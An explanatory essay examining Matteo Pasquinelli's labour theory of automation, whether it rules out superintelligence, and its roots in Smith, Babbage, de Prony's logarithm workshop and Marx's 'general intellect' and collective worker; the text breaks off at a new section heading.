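# The labour theory of automation and the possibility of superintelligence

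## What the labour theory says about AI, and the question of superintelligence

The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), argues that artificial intelligence (AI) owes its design to "the intelligence of labour and social relations" and not to the biology of the brain. His thesis, which he calls the labour theory of automation, is that a machine's design imitates a division of labour that people had already worked out. On this theory, people cooperate on a job, split it into steps and settle into routines, and only then can an engineer build a device that follows the same steps. Pasquinelli credits the idea to Adam Smith, Charles Babbage and Karl Marx. His own contribution is to apply it to neural networks, the kind of software behind nearly all current AI.

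Pasquinelli's example is the self-driving car. A driver on a busy street makes many small decisions, often without conscious thought, such as when to ease off, let a van in or wait for a cyclist. The car's neural network has to reproduce those decisions, and in training it learns correlations between the car's surroundings and how a driver uses the wheel and pedals. For Pasquinelli, the attempt to automate driving has shown how much thinking goes into work that most people had considered manual. Not all of that thinking comes from the individual driver, because drivers follow traffic laws and an unwritten local code that no single driver invented. He concludes that "all labour is logic", and that this is why an engineer can turn it into a model.

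When Pasquinelli wrote, the self-driving car was still a "contested project", and he quoted Elon Musk's admission in 2021 that the general problem was hard. Driverless rides are now an ordinary business in some cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was offering them in 14 US cities by September 2026, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). This supports the thesis, because a car that works is better evidence that driving can become a model than a car that crashes. But it counts against reading the theory as a forecast that machines will fall short.

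The example also stretches the phrase "division of labour", since one person drives a car. Pasquinelli avoids this problem by treating traffic as a form of cooperation, and by the end of the book he has broadened what a machine copies to any "external configuration of space, time, relations, and operations". This description includes driving, but it may be so broad that it includes everything.

### The Marxist vocabulary

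A taxi firm is enough to illustrate most of the terms that the theory takes from Marx.

The division of labour means splitting work into tasks that different people do. It happens inside a workplace, where one person drives and another handles the bookings, and across society, where some people drive taxis and others grow wheat. Living labour is work that people are doing now, such as the driver's shift. Dead labour is past work that survives in machines and materials, such as the car, the fuel and the booking software. Labour power is the capacity to work, which the driver sells for a wage. A firm that buys eight hours of it still has to get the driver to do the work.

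Marx uses "value" in a narrower sense than ordinary speech does. The value of a commodity (a thing for sale) is the labour time that a society needs to produce it, with its usual tools and average skill. Sunlight is useful but has no value in this sense, because nobody has to work to produce it. Marx's claim that machines create no value therefore doesn't mean that they are useless.

People are alienated when what they make becomes a power over them that they do not control. For example, if the firm uses recordings of its drivers' trips to train the cars that will replace them, it turns the drivers' own skill against them.

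In 1858, Marx used the phrase "general intellect" for social knowledge that has become a force of production, adding to output as a machine does. His "collective worker" (*Gesamtarbeiter*) is the whole body of cooperating workers and their machines, treated as one producer. Pasquinelli translates this as "general worker" and describes it as a sort of super-organism. In *The Automation of General Intelligence* (2023), a version of the book's last chapter for the magazine e-flux, he calls large AI models the nearest thing yet to a mechanised general intellect, because companies build them out of the text, images and records of whole societies.

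### How the models learn

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. A large model can have more than a trillion of them. To train a network, software repeatedly runs examples through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Language models start with next-token prediction, in which they learn to guess the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

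Pasquinelli likens training to the way industrial machines were developed, through trial and error around a routine. The comparison works well for next-token prediction on human writing, where every right answer is something a person once wrote. It fits reinforcement learning less closely, because the model makes its own attempts and the scorer may be a program that checks whether code runs. This training still depends on human labour, since people choose the task and usually write the checker, but the model no longer has a human performance to copy at each step.

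### Agents and superintelligence

An agent is a system that selects actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A chess program, which picks moves that lead towards a win, is a very limited agent. By this definition, an agent does not have to be conscious.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the usual reference for superintelligence. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) defines it as a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain". A slightly looser definition is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all cognitive work. The chess program meets neither definition, however well it plays, because it can do only one thing.

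Bostrom gives several reasons for thinking such a system is possible. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Engineers can copy a program, and each copy starts with everything its predecessors learned, while every human child has to begin again. He also describes what he calls the singularity hypothesis, in which a "seed AI" designs a smarter version of itself, the new version does the same, and the cycles speed up until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. In 2009, Bostrom did not think even human-level AI was close, and he declined to say whether it would take decades or centuries.

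Bostrom and Pasquinelli's disagreement begins with human intelligence. Bostrom starts from the brain. He argues that human brains are responsible for complex social organisation and that every invention has passed through somebody's intellect. Pasquinelli starts from social cooperation and treats the intelligence of machines as a product of it. Bostrom also recognises collective intelligence, and lists scientific journals, peer review and the patent system among the ways to raise it. But it is easy to imagine putting a better brain in a data centre if intelligence is fundamentally a property of brains, and less clear what one would put there if it is a property of societies.

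### Pasquinelli's dismissals

Seven years before the book, Pasquinelli (2016), in *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning*, treated the fear of superintelligence as a symptom of overactive theory of mind, the ability to guess at the intentions of others. People who overuse this ability find minds where there are none. He calls AI "animism for the rich" and writes that the engineers of California worry about their computers waking up as a substitute for confronting political questions. He thinks the worry also has a political effect, because whoever believes in the autonomy of AI supports the autonomy of capital against that of society.

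Pasquinelli may be right about the engineers, but that doesn't settle anything about the machines, since people can fear a real danger for neurotic reasons. He also flatly claims that machine intelligence "will never be autonomous from humankind", because it is a working part of industrial planning, marketing, security and finance. This is a fair account of what machine learning was used for in 2016, but it is hard to see how it supports "never". Later in the essay he allows an exception, perhaps half in jest, saying that if the singularity ever happens it will be a financial one, and that the thing that wakes up will most likely be your bank.

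In the introduction to *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli classes "superhuman intelligence" as folklore, alongside the *Terminator* films. Such myths, he argues, have served since the industrial age to hide the role of workers. His stronger objection is that the people who tell these stories never give enough technical detail to show which algorithms would implement superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's 2009 essay, which names possible routes, from hand-written programs to scanning and simulating a whole brain, but no algorithm. It doesn't show that superintelligence is impossible, though, because inventions don't come with a specification in advance, and nobody in 1950 could have said which algorithm would drive a taxi across San Francisco.

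The book's conclusion contains what looks more like a technical result. Pasquinelli cites a September 2021 paper by the computer scientist Neil Thompson and others on the costs of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He infers that the "intelligence explosion" is a "mirage" and that "current AI" runs no risk of becoming Bostrom's superintelligence.

The same group had set out its analysis a year earlier, in Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues' *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). In theory, halving a model's error takes at least four times as many training examples. The number of parameters has to grow along with the examples, and the computing needed for training depends on their product, so it goes up at least sixteenfold. In practice, the increase was larger on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The group estimated that computing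 had grown with roughly the ninth power of performance, which means that halving the error takes about 500 times as much computing.

Thompson and colleagues wrote that progress was becoming unsustainable "along current lines" and would need much more efficient methods, but they did not conclude that it would stop. They thought large improvements might be possible because actual costs were so far above the minimum. Developers have since paid for far larger training runs and also made them more efficient. Pasquinelli's claim here is therefore about the price of one family of methods around 2020 and has nothing to do with labour. The e-flux version of the chapter leaves the passage out, and the rest of the argument reads just as well without it.

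Pasquinelli (2023) comes closest to a claim of impossibility on his web page for the book, where he calls the idea that AI may become autonomous "pure fantasy". He argues from the labour theory that algorithms have always imitated social relations and the organisation of labour, and that their purpose remains "blind automation". But he takes "autonomous" to mean "sentient", giving the example of someone who thought that Google's chatbot LaMDA had feelings, and neither an agent nor a superintelligence has to be sentient. He would also need a further argument to show that what algorithms have always done limits what they can do in the future.

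Pasquinelli dismisses superintelligence without proving it impossible, and some of what he says suggests that it could be possible. He describes machine learning as "the automation of automation", because training now fits the machine to its task, which an engineer used to do by hand. A machine that takes over the design of machines is close to the seed AI. He also calls for a culture of invention that "never entirely relinquishes agency and intelligence to automation", which would have little point if people could not hand these over.

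### Exclusion and redescription

There are two quite different things that a believer in the labour theory might conclude about superintelligence.

The exclusion claim is that the labour theory implies an autonomous superintelligent agent is impossible in principle. A machine that costs too much, or that voters refuse to allow, is still possible in principle.

The redescription claim is that such an agent is still possible under the theory and would be alienated social labour, meaning people's own knowledge and cooperation acting on them as a power they do not control. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from Pasquinelli, who calls any technology, including AI, a "crystallisation of a productive social process". On this reading, the danger Bostrom describes remains, and the theory adds an account of the agent's origin.

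Redescription needs little more than the theory itself. Exclusion needs an extra premise, one that leads from "AI comes out of human labour" to "AI can never outdo people or escape their control". Steel comes out of human labour too, and it is harder than any hand. Five considerations might supply what is missing:

- AI originates in labour. Its design and its data come from what people had already done, so perhaps it can only rearrange that.
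- AI depends on living labour. Pasquinelli holds that workers "always will be" necessary to produce its data and keep it running.
- AI is supposedly average. If training on the work of millions gives the statistical middle of it, no model could beat the best of them.
- AI cannot create value, since in Marx only living labour does that. This might limit how far a capitalist economy can replace people with machines.
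- Intelligence is social. If it belongs to people who cooperate, a single superintelligent mind may be a muddle, like a market with one trader.

These points bear on different words in the claim that the labour theory rules out an autonomous superintelligent agent. Averageness would count against "superintelligent". Dependence counts against "autonomous", but doesn't make the machine less capable. The social nature of intelligence counts mostly against a single "agent". The origin of AI in labour could count against any of the three, but only if there is some reason why a product must have the limits of its producers. The point about value doesn't count directly against any of them, because it would take a further argument to get from what a machine is worth to what it can do.

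## Labour theory of automation: machines modelled on the division of labour

The best evidence for the labour theory of automation comes from the 1820s, when the English mathematician Charles Babbage set out to build a machine to calculate mathematical tables. Babbage modelled it on a French workforce of human calculators, and the engineer who organised that workforce had taken the idea of dividing the work from Adam Smith's account of pin-making. This chain of influence is well documented, but it is less clear how much it proves about machines in general.

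### From pins to logarithms

In *Of The Division of Labor*, the opening chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith gave three reasons why splitting up work raises output. Workers become more skilful at their one task, they lose no time switching between tasks, and they have machines to help them. He thought the machines were "originally owing to the division of labour", because a person who does one simple thing all day is likely to notice an easier way of doing it. His example is a boy whose job on an early steam engine was to open and shut a valve as the piston moved. The boy tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the engine so that the valve worked by itself, which left him free to play.

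Pasquinelli reads Smith as the first to recognise that people invent machines by imitating the way a workplace organises its tasks. A blog post, *A Nitpicky post on Matteo Pasquinelli's The Eye of the Master*, objects that Smith never says this. Smith says that workers invent things because they have their minds on one operation and would like to be spared it, but he makes no claim about what the invention will look like. The post is right about the text. Smith also credits people who build machines for a living, and "philosophers", whose trade is to observe everything and who can invent without copying a workshop because they can combine things that seem to have nothing in common.

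Daston's (2017) lecture *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* describes how the division of labour spread from pin-making to calculation in France. A project begun in 1791 to celebrate the new decimal system required the engineer Gaspard de Prony to produce the logarithms of some 200,000 numbers to at least fourteen decimal places. Astronomers and navigators relied on printed tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. De Prony realised that he would not live to finish, even with three or four able helpers. Then he happened on Smith's chapter in a bookshop and decided to "manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins".

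In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony describes dividing his workers into three sections. The first, four or five mathematicians "of very high merit", chose the formulas. The second, seven or eight people who knew some higher mathematics, turned the formulas into numbers, sent these to the third section and checked the results. The third, sixty to eighty people, filled in the sheets by adding and subtracting. Most of them knew no other arithmetic, and some were unemployed hairdressers. They did about a thousand sums a day, and two groups did the same calculations so that each could check the other. De Prony noticed that the sheets with the fewest mistakes tended to come from the people with the least education.

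### The method of differences

People who could only add were able to produce such tables using the method of differences. To work out each value of x² + x + 41 from scratch, for example, a clerk has to multiply. But if somebody has already worked out the first few values, the gaps between them, and the amount by which each gap is larger than the last, the clerk can find the remaining values by addition alone.

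| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | |
| 4 | 61 | | |

The second difference is always 2, because the gap between the value at x and the value at x + 1 is 2x + 2, which grows by 2 whenever x grows by 1. A clerk who knows no algebra can therefore continue the table indefinitely. Adding 2 to the last gap, 8, gives 10, and adding 10 to 61 gives 71, the value for x = 5. The next gap is 12 and the next value is 83.

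A formula with x³ needs one more column, one with x⁴ needs two more, and so on. Logarithms are harder because their differences never become constant. But over a short stretch of the table, a formula of this kind can closely approximate the logarithm. The skilled sections had to find the formulas and supply new starting numbers for each stretch, and the clerks could do the rest.

Babbage, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), showed how a mechanism could do the clerks' part. He asked the reader to imagine three clocks, A, B and C, each with a single hand and a string. When someone pulls a clock's string, it strikes the number its hand points to. Each stroke of B moves A's hand on by one, and each stroke of C moves B's hand on by one. For the table above, A starts at 41, B at 2 and C at 2. Pulling A's string gives the first value, 41. Pulling B's string makes it strike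 twice, which moves A to 43. Pulling C's string makes it strike twice, which moves B to 4. The next round gives 43 and moves A to 47.

These clocks correspond to the columns of the clerk's sheet, and the strings follow the order in which the clerk does the sums. This is a clear case of a machine whose design imitates a division of labour. Babbage planned to replace de Prony's third section with the real machine, which he called the Difference Engine, and to leave the work of the other two sections to people.

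Babbage's Difference Engine is a less clear case of a machine that imitates the intelligence of workers. De Prony was already lecturing on the method of differences when he thought of the workshop, so the mathematics came before the division of labour, and the clerks in the third section helped devise neither. Pasquinelli credits "the applied division of labour, rather than abstract mathematics" with the invention of automated computation, but de Prony clearly needed both. Daston thinks the most important people were the middle section, who broke a difficult formula into thousands of easy steps. She calls their skill "analytical intelligence" and regards it as a kind of management. This is hard to reconcile with the "spontaneous intelligence" that Pasquinelli attributes to cooperating workers. It doesn't refute the labour theory, which only requires that people had already worked out the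 division of labour, since mathematicians are workers too.

### Babbage's two principles

Babbage drew two lessons from the division of labour. The first was that it "suggests the contrivance of tools and machinery to execute its processes". Part of his reasoning was Smith's point about attention, but he went further than Smith by adding that, once each process needs only a simple tool, joining the tools and driving them from one source of power makes a machine. On this account, the parts of the machine correspond to the tasks of the workshop. The historian Simon Schaffer, in a 1994 article that *A Nitpicky post* quotes, called this a "reinterpretation" of Smith. Babbage thought workers were probably the best people to devise the simple tools, but that combining them took "far other habits", including mechanical drawing and a wide knowledge of machinery.

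The second lesson is that dividing a job lowers the wage bill, because the employer can buy exactly the skill that each part needs. Babbage thought this was the most important cause of cheap manufactures and that everyone had missed it, though he later found that an Italian economist, Melchiorre Gioia, had made the point before him. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two need a skilled worker paid 6 an hour and eight need only a worker paid 2. If the skilled worker does everything, the job costs 60. If the employer splits it, the skilled hours cost 12 and the others 16, for a total of 28, without anyone working faster or using a machine.

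Babbage used real figures from the English pin trade, where ten people shared the work and a pound of pins took a little over seven and a half hours of labour, at a cost of about 13 pence. Their pay ranged from 4½ pence a day for a boy to 72 pence for the man who coated the pins with tin. If that man had done every step himself, at the same speed as the others, the labour would have cost about 46 pence.

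Both principles start from splitting up the work, but they can have opposite effects on mechanisation. Dividing the work makes it easier to mechanise, but giving the easy parts to cheaper workers reduces what a machine can save. In the example with round numbers, a machine that takes over the eight easy hours saves 48 if the skilled worker has been doing them, but only 16 if the employer has already given them to someone cheaper. This may partly explain why human calculators lasted so long, though Daston puts more weight on the machines being expensive and unreliable. The first one to sell in any numbers, the Arithmometer, dates from 1820, and its makers had sold only 500 by 1865.

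Babbage never finished the Difference Engine. He built only about a ninth of it, a section with three columns of five figures each, which Daston says remained "a party entertainment". The argument for building the engine was more about accuracy than wages. According to *Automatic Computation*, a study of Babbage's methods, his advocate Dionysius Lardner counted more than 3,700 errors in forty volumes of printed tables, all admitted by their publishers. Lardner argued that only a machine could be trusted to get the numbers right. His argument explains why people wanted the engine but not where its design came from, so the labour theory can accept it.

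Schaffer examined the labour that went into Babbage's engine. As Pasquinelli recounts, he traced Babbage's ideas more to workshops across England than to the universities. Babbage had a long and bitter quarrel with Joseph Clement, the engineer he employed to build the machine. Schaffer argued that machines could look intelligent only if the people who ran them stayed out of sight. In a chapter on Babbage, Bullock cites Schaffer for the claim that Babbage and his circle changed how people thought about the workforce as well as calculation.

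### What Marx and Braverman added

Marx, in *Marx's Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, copied out Babbage's definition of a machine and agreed with it "in one sense". He stressed that the simple tools a machine combines are themselves products of the division of labour. A few years earlier, in the notebooks later published as the *Grundrisse*, he had written that new machines usually arise because the division of labour makes workers' operations more and more mechanical, until at some point a mechanism can take their place. Pasquinelli (2025), in the lecture *Vectors for Workers*, sets this passage against the idea that industry advances by applying science.

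Babbage and Marx also both thought that a factory has fixed proportions. In Babbage's figures, fixing the heads on a pound of pins took four hours and sharpening the points took eighteen minutes, so one worker sharpening points could keep about thirteen others busy fixing heads. A factory with any other ratio would pay some workers while they were idle. Babbage concluded that once a manufacturer had found the best number of workers, any factory that did not employ a multiple of that number would have higher costs. In *Capital*, Marx wrote that the division of labour creates "a fixed mathematical relation or ratio" between the groups that make up the collective worker.

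Pasquinelli also sees Babbage's wage principle as one source of Marx's idea of surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond what their wages cover. Pasquinelli says Marx "overturned" the industrialist's point of view, in the sense that Babbage was advising factory owners while Marx asked what the arrangement did to the workers.

Economists had largely forgotten this part of Babbage's work when the American writer Harry Braverman returned to it in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). Braverman gave the wage principle its modern name, the "Babbage principle", and argued that nobody had understood it better than Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management" in the early twentieth century. Under Taylor's system, managers collected what the workers knew about their trade, reduced it to rules and then moved all the planning into an office. They gave each worker written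 instructions, usually a day ahead, that set out the task and how to do it. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution. In *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, a review of the research that followed him, Qin and Cheon (2026) explain the result he called deskilling, in which workers who do only narrow steps need less training, earn less and lose control over the whole process.

Braverman's account fills a gap in the labour theory. Babbage pictured an intelligent workman who notices the best angle for a cutting tool, but noticing this is far from designing a machine. Taylor's planning office provides the intermediate step by turning what the workers know into a written procedure. A sufficiently detailed procedure is close to the specification for a machine.

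Managers may not often have got that far. Qin and Cheon report complaints that Braverman romanticised craft work and treated workers as passive. Andrew Friedman later found that managers often gave workers some freedom because close control had its limits. Where they did, part of the method stayed in the workers' heads, so an engineer had no complete procedure to copy.

Alan Turing applied similar reasoning to computers. In a 1947 lecture that Pasquinelli quotes, Turing divided the people around an early computer into "masters", who wrote its instructions, and "servants", who fed it with cards. He expected the machine to take over from both, because once a technique becomes "stereotyped" somebody can write instructions for it. He also thought that the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery. Pasquinelli uses the lecture to show that the founders of computing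 thought in terms of the division of labour, and he objects to its hierarchical tone. But the lecture also shows that the theory sets no limit on how far up the hierarchy automation can go, even though Babbage had left de Prony's mathematicians at the top.

### Four families of theory

Pasquinelli has since treated the labour theory as one of several theories of automation. In *AI at Work*, Pasquinelli, Alaimo and Gandini (2024) divided the political economy of automation into three groups and mentioned a possible fourth, which Pasquinelli's 2025 lecture lists alongside the other three. All four are meant to explain why machines take one form and not another.

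*Standpoint theories* begin with conflict. Marx remarked that one could write a history of the inventions since 1830 that served only to arm capital against workers' revolts. *Labour theories*, which include those of Smith (on Pasquinelli's reading), Babbage and Braverman, begin with the way people divide work. *Metric theories* begin with the idea that techniques for measuring work suggest new machines. The historian Moshe Postone argued, for example, that a new way of organising time in fourteenth-century Europe created the need for more exact clocks. *Value theories* begin with profit and usually explain little about how a machine works inside.

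Pasquinelli regards the four as entangled and wants to combine them. He admits to leaving out theories in which the state or the army drives invention. In a review of *The Eye of the Master*, the legal scholar Sergio Gamonal (2026) thinks this is a serious omission and that weapons have mattered as much as the division of labour.

Value theorists disagree about whether capital shapes machines or merely selects them. Ramin Ramtin, in *Capital and Automation* (1991), took the first view. He held that a technology under capitalism has to get more unpaid labour out of the working day, and that this requirement is built into the machine's technical features. Writers influenced by the economist Joseph Schumpeter take the second view, that technology develops by its own logic and capital then selects what suits it. Andreas Malm's history of the steam engine gives an example of selection. British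 mill owners already had water power, and steam was neither cheaper nor more productive. On Malm's account, they chose steam because it let them move to the towns and keep their workers to regular hours.

The two views are closer than they look, because selecting among designs before they are built is a way of shaping them. As the economist Ernest Mandel pointed out, big firms in the twentieth century turned invention into an organised business of their own. A firm that pays its engineers can reject a design before anyone has built it, and the engineers soon learn what not to propose. But neither view requires the design to come from an earlier division of labour. Owners who select designs will take any profitable machine, including one that doesn't imitate workers, and owners who shape designs can also seek control and profit without imitating workers.

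*Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, Pasquinelli's 2024 reply to a reviewer, criticises scholars who notice that two things have the same form, such as money and abstract thought, and conclude that one produced the other. He thinks a resemblance can reasonably suggest a hypothesis but is a poor basis for a thesis. The Difference Engine meets this fairly high standard of proof because Babbage wrote down whom he wanted to replace and with what, but few machines have such a record. In the 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli finds a "structural isomorphism" (a sameness of form) between labour, automation and commodities in AI, which sounds a lot like the reasoning he had criticised.

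### Machines that copied nobody

Babbage's own chapter on the division of labour describes a case that is awkward for the theory, an American machine for making pins. Like the hand workers, it drew out the wire, cut it to length, and ground a rough point and then a finer one. But the hand workers made the head of the pin from a second wire, which they wound into a spiral, cut into pieces and hammered on to the shaft. Hammering on the heads took more than half of all the labour. The machine instead made the head by squeezing the end of the pin's own wire into a cone-shaped hollow, so it had no counterpart to the biggest job in the workshop.

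Calculating machines raise the same difficulty. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal was trying to sell one in the 1640s, about 150 years before de Prony hired his clerks. Even if Pascal's machine copied the rules that anybody follows in doing a sum, it was modelled on work but not on a division of labour. Daston says that later machines "rarely calculated in the way that humans had been taught to". The Seguin machine, for instance, multiplied by handling each number as a sum of powers of ten, rather than by repeated addition.

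Sometimes the division of labour came after the machine. Daston's example is the office that produced the *Nautical Almanac*, Britain's official tables for navigators. The office introduced calculating machines around 1930. Before that, the superintendent, Leslie Comrie, could tell W. F. Doaken to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive the finished tables four or five months later. With the machines, the same job took six or seven people and more than a hundred sets of instructions. For another set of tables, Comrie planned to have clerks punch twelve million figures on to 300,000 cards. Georges Bolle, head of accounting at a French railway, had a motto for this kind of change: "First organize, then mechanize". Bolle was organising an office to use machines that already existed, although his motto sounds like the labour theory.

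The *Almanac* counts against the claim that the machine copies a division of labour already in place, but it supports Babbage's wage principle, that employers divide work in order to buy cheaper labour. The machines allowed Comrie to replace well-paid calculators, many of whom worked at home, with young women on low wages, and the new methods were at least 20 per cent cheaper.

The steam engine is harder to fit into the labour theory. Braverman and Pasquinelli both point out that it led to the science of thermodynamics, not the other way round, which is a good argument against the view that science always comes first. But a machine can come before the science without copying any workers, and a piston driven by steam does not reproduce anyone's movements. The boy in Smith's example did automate a job with his string, but the job of opening and shutting that valve existed only because of the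 engine.

A defender of the theory could stretch "division of labour" to cover all these cases. *AI at Work* mentions one way of doing so, a principle that the programmer Melvin Conway published in 1968. Conway claimed that an organisation that designs a system will copy its own lines of communication in the design. If three teams write a program, it will probably have three parts. That may well be true, but the program's structure then matches the organisation of its designers, which needn't resemble the way anyone did the job before.

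The labour theory describes a frequent pattern well, but it fails as a universal law unless "division of labour" means any organised human activity. It works best where many people were already doing a job and someone had broken it into steps simple enough to write down. In the introduction to *The Eye of the Master*, Pasquinelli says that innovation has "often originated" in the imitation of collective work, which the history supports. But in the 2024 reply he makes the broader claim about "automation and technology in general".

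The exclusion claim needs more support than that. The inventor of the pin machine discarded half the procedure that workers had used to make pins, so a machine need not follow a procedure that people have already carried out. If it had to, there would at least be an argument that no machine could do what people had never done. Even the Difference Engine, which kept the clerks' procedure almost exactly, was supposed to be faster than the clerks and to make no mistakes.

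## General intellect and the collective worker

Marx also asked what happens when so much of a society's knowledge has gone into its machines that the people working beside them hardly seem to matter. In the *Grundrisse* notebooks, he expected the knowledge in machinery to replace labour as the main source of wealth, and capitalism to collapse as a result. In his second answer, in *Capital* about ten years later, capitalism survives, and he writes about the collective worker instead of the "general intellect".

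### The Fragment on Machines

Marx wrote the passage now called the "Fragment on Machines" in February 1858, in notes meant only for himself. It was first published in 1939, and its title comes from a 1964 Italian translation. Its main subject is fixed capital, which stays in the workplace through many rounds of production. A spinning machine is fixed capital, but the cotton it uses up is not.

Marx's argument in the *Grundrisse* starts with capitalists' constant efforts to reduce the labour in each product. They bring in machines and apply science to production, until the worker stands to one side as a "watchman and regulator". Output then depends less on the hours people work than on the state of science and on how society combines its efforts. But capitalism still measures wealth in labour time, and its profits still come from workers' unpaid hours. Marx calls capital "the moving contradiction"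 because it keeps reducing the labour time by which it measures wealth. Once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, he argues, labour time must stop being the measure, and production for exchange "breaks down". The workers would then take over their own surplus labour, and society would measure its wealth in free time.

Marx mentions the general intellect only once in this argument. He lists locomotives, telegraphs and self-acting mules (automatic spinning machines) and calls them "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". He writes that the growth of fixed capital shows how far social knowledge has become a direct force of production, and how far the general intellect has come to control the conditions of social life.

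A few pages earlier in the *Grundrisse*, Marx warns against confusing a machine with its role as capital. Machinery would still be useful if it were no longer capital, just as gold would be if it were no longer money. He thinks machinery makes workers dependent only because they work with it as wage workers.

### Thompson's phrase

Marx wrote "general intellect" in English, and the source of the phrase was long unknown. In *General intellect* (2001), the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno suggested that it echoed Rousseau's general will or Aristotle's "active mind". In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019), Pasquinelli found a closer source in William Thompson, a utopian socialist who published *An Inquiry Into the Principles of the Distribution of Wealth* in 1824. Thompson counted the knowledge needed to direct work as part of labour. He also warned that knowledge could become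 "an instrument, capable of being detached from labour and opposed to it".

Marx quotes this warning in a footnote to *Capital*, beside a passage that closely resembles the *Grundrisse* on science as an alien power. This is good evidence that Thompson influenced Marx's idea. The evidence that Marx took the phrase "general intellect" from him is weaker, because other people were using it too. In 1828, during a campaign for popular education known as the March of Intellect, *The London Magazine* wrote about the progress of "the general intellect of the country".

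Thompson also used "general intellect" differently, to mean something that exists in people. He complained that the general intellect of the community was "stunted or perverted in infancy", largely because men kept knowledge from women. Marx moved the phrase into a paragraph about railways and telegraphs, and the later dispute is largely about whether he should have.

### The collective worker

Pasquinelli suggests several reasons why Marx gave up the idea of the general intellect. Thompson and another radical, Thomas Hodgskin, had emphasised "mental labour", and Marx thought this glorified the gifted artisan and the engineer at the expense of collective labour. Knowledge was also a poor slogan for a single class, because campaigns for education appeal to the whole country. And Marx had long held that labour shapes knowledge rather than the reverse. These motives are plausible, but Pasquinelli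 is inferring them. The worry about glorifying a few inventors doesn't fit Hodgskin well, because he believed that almost everybody did both mental and bodily work.

The collective worker belongs first to manufacture, Marx's term for workshops that divided up handicraft work. In *Capital Volume One*, he dates this period from roughly the middle of the sixteenth century to the last third of the eighteenth. One operation needs strength, another skill and another attention, and nobody has all of these in equal measure. Once the employer has separated the operations, the strong person can do the heavy job and the careful person the delicate one. The workshop as a whole then has every quality it needs at a high level, even though each member may have only one. Babbage's wage principle describes the same division of work from the employer's side.

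Under this arrangement, workers lose their knowledge of the whole job. An independent craftsman has to plan and judge as well as make things. In the workshop, only the whole body of workers needs those abilities, and the employer exercises them on its behalf. Marx traces this separation of planning and judgement from the individual worker through three stages. When people work side by side, the capitalist already represents their unity and will. Manufacture then reduces each of them to a fragment, and large-scale industry completes the process by making science a productive force separate from labour.

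Pasquinelli calls the collective worker a "personification of the general intellect" and sees in it the beginnings of the cyborg, part human and part machine. This goes further than Marx's account of manufacture, in which the collective worker consists solely of specialised workers. When Marx calls it an item of machinery, he means that the workers themselves were the machinery. Including actual machines is a sensible way to extend the idea to factories, and it is necessary for applying the idea to AI.

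The change of concept also changes the forecast. The general intellect was supposed to bring down capitalism by making labour time irrelevant, but in *Capital* the same growth of knowledge helps employers get more out of their workers.

### The Italian reading

The fragment became famous through *operaismo* ("workerism"), a current of Italian Marxism that studied the factory from the workers' side. Its journal *Quaderni Rossi* published the 1964 translation. Virno later joked that Marxists turn to the fragment whenever they are in a tight spot, as the hero of a western turns to the Old Testament. By 1990 he and others were using the fragment to explain post-Fordism, the economy that followed the mass assembly line, in which far more work consisted of communicating and solving problems.

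Virno thinks Marx made a basic mistake by placing the whole of the general intellect in machines. He argues that much of it exists only as living labour, in people talking and acting together. He includes imagination, ethical attitudes and informal know-how, and above all the general abilities to speak, learn, remember, abstract and reflect on oneself. For him, the general intellect is the power to think, not its products, such as a book or a formula. His model is therefore the ordinary speaker rather than the scientist, since anyone who knows a language can say something nobody has said before. Virno says that such competences "cannot be objectified in machinery".

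Virno's account creates a difficulty for the labour theory of automation. In the workplace he describes, everyone brings the same general abilities, and the technical division of labour matters much less than it did in pin-making. If he is right, a machine has less to copy in the way Babbage had in mind.

The sociologist Romano Alquati had reached a more practical version of the same idea thirty years earlier. In the early 1960s he interviewed workers at the Olivetti computer factory in Ivrea. Pasquinelli explains in *The Labour of Information*, an excerpt from his 2023 book, that this research led to a distinction between control information and valorising information. Control information is what the firm's bureaucracy collects to watch the workers and direct production. Valorising information is what the workers contribute through the small measurements and decisions they make all day,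 which shape the product and keep the machines running properly.

Suppose a press operator notices that a sheet of metal is slightly thick and adjusts the pressure. This adjustment is valorising information, and without it the sheets would be scrap. The firm's count of sheets per hour is control information.

Virno thought this knowledge stays with living people, whereas Alquati thought workers constantly pass it on to the means of production. Alquati later gave separate names to the information that ends up in archives and the information that ends up in techniques and machines. In *Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine* (2014), Pasquinelli applied Alquati's idea to the internet. Google's PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages, has developed along with the behaviour of its users, so their valorising information becomes part of the company's fixed capital.

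Alquati's version has held up better than Virno's. In his 2025 lecture, Pasquinelli called the release of ChatGPT in 2022 the symbolic end of the "knowledge society", whose believers had underestimated how easily knowledge could be automated. Virno made a similar mistake, although he never shared their optimism about who would benefit.

### The dispute over the text

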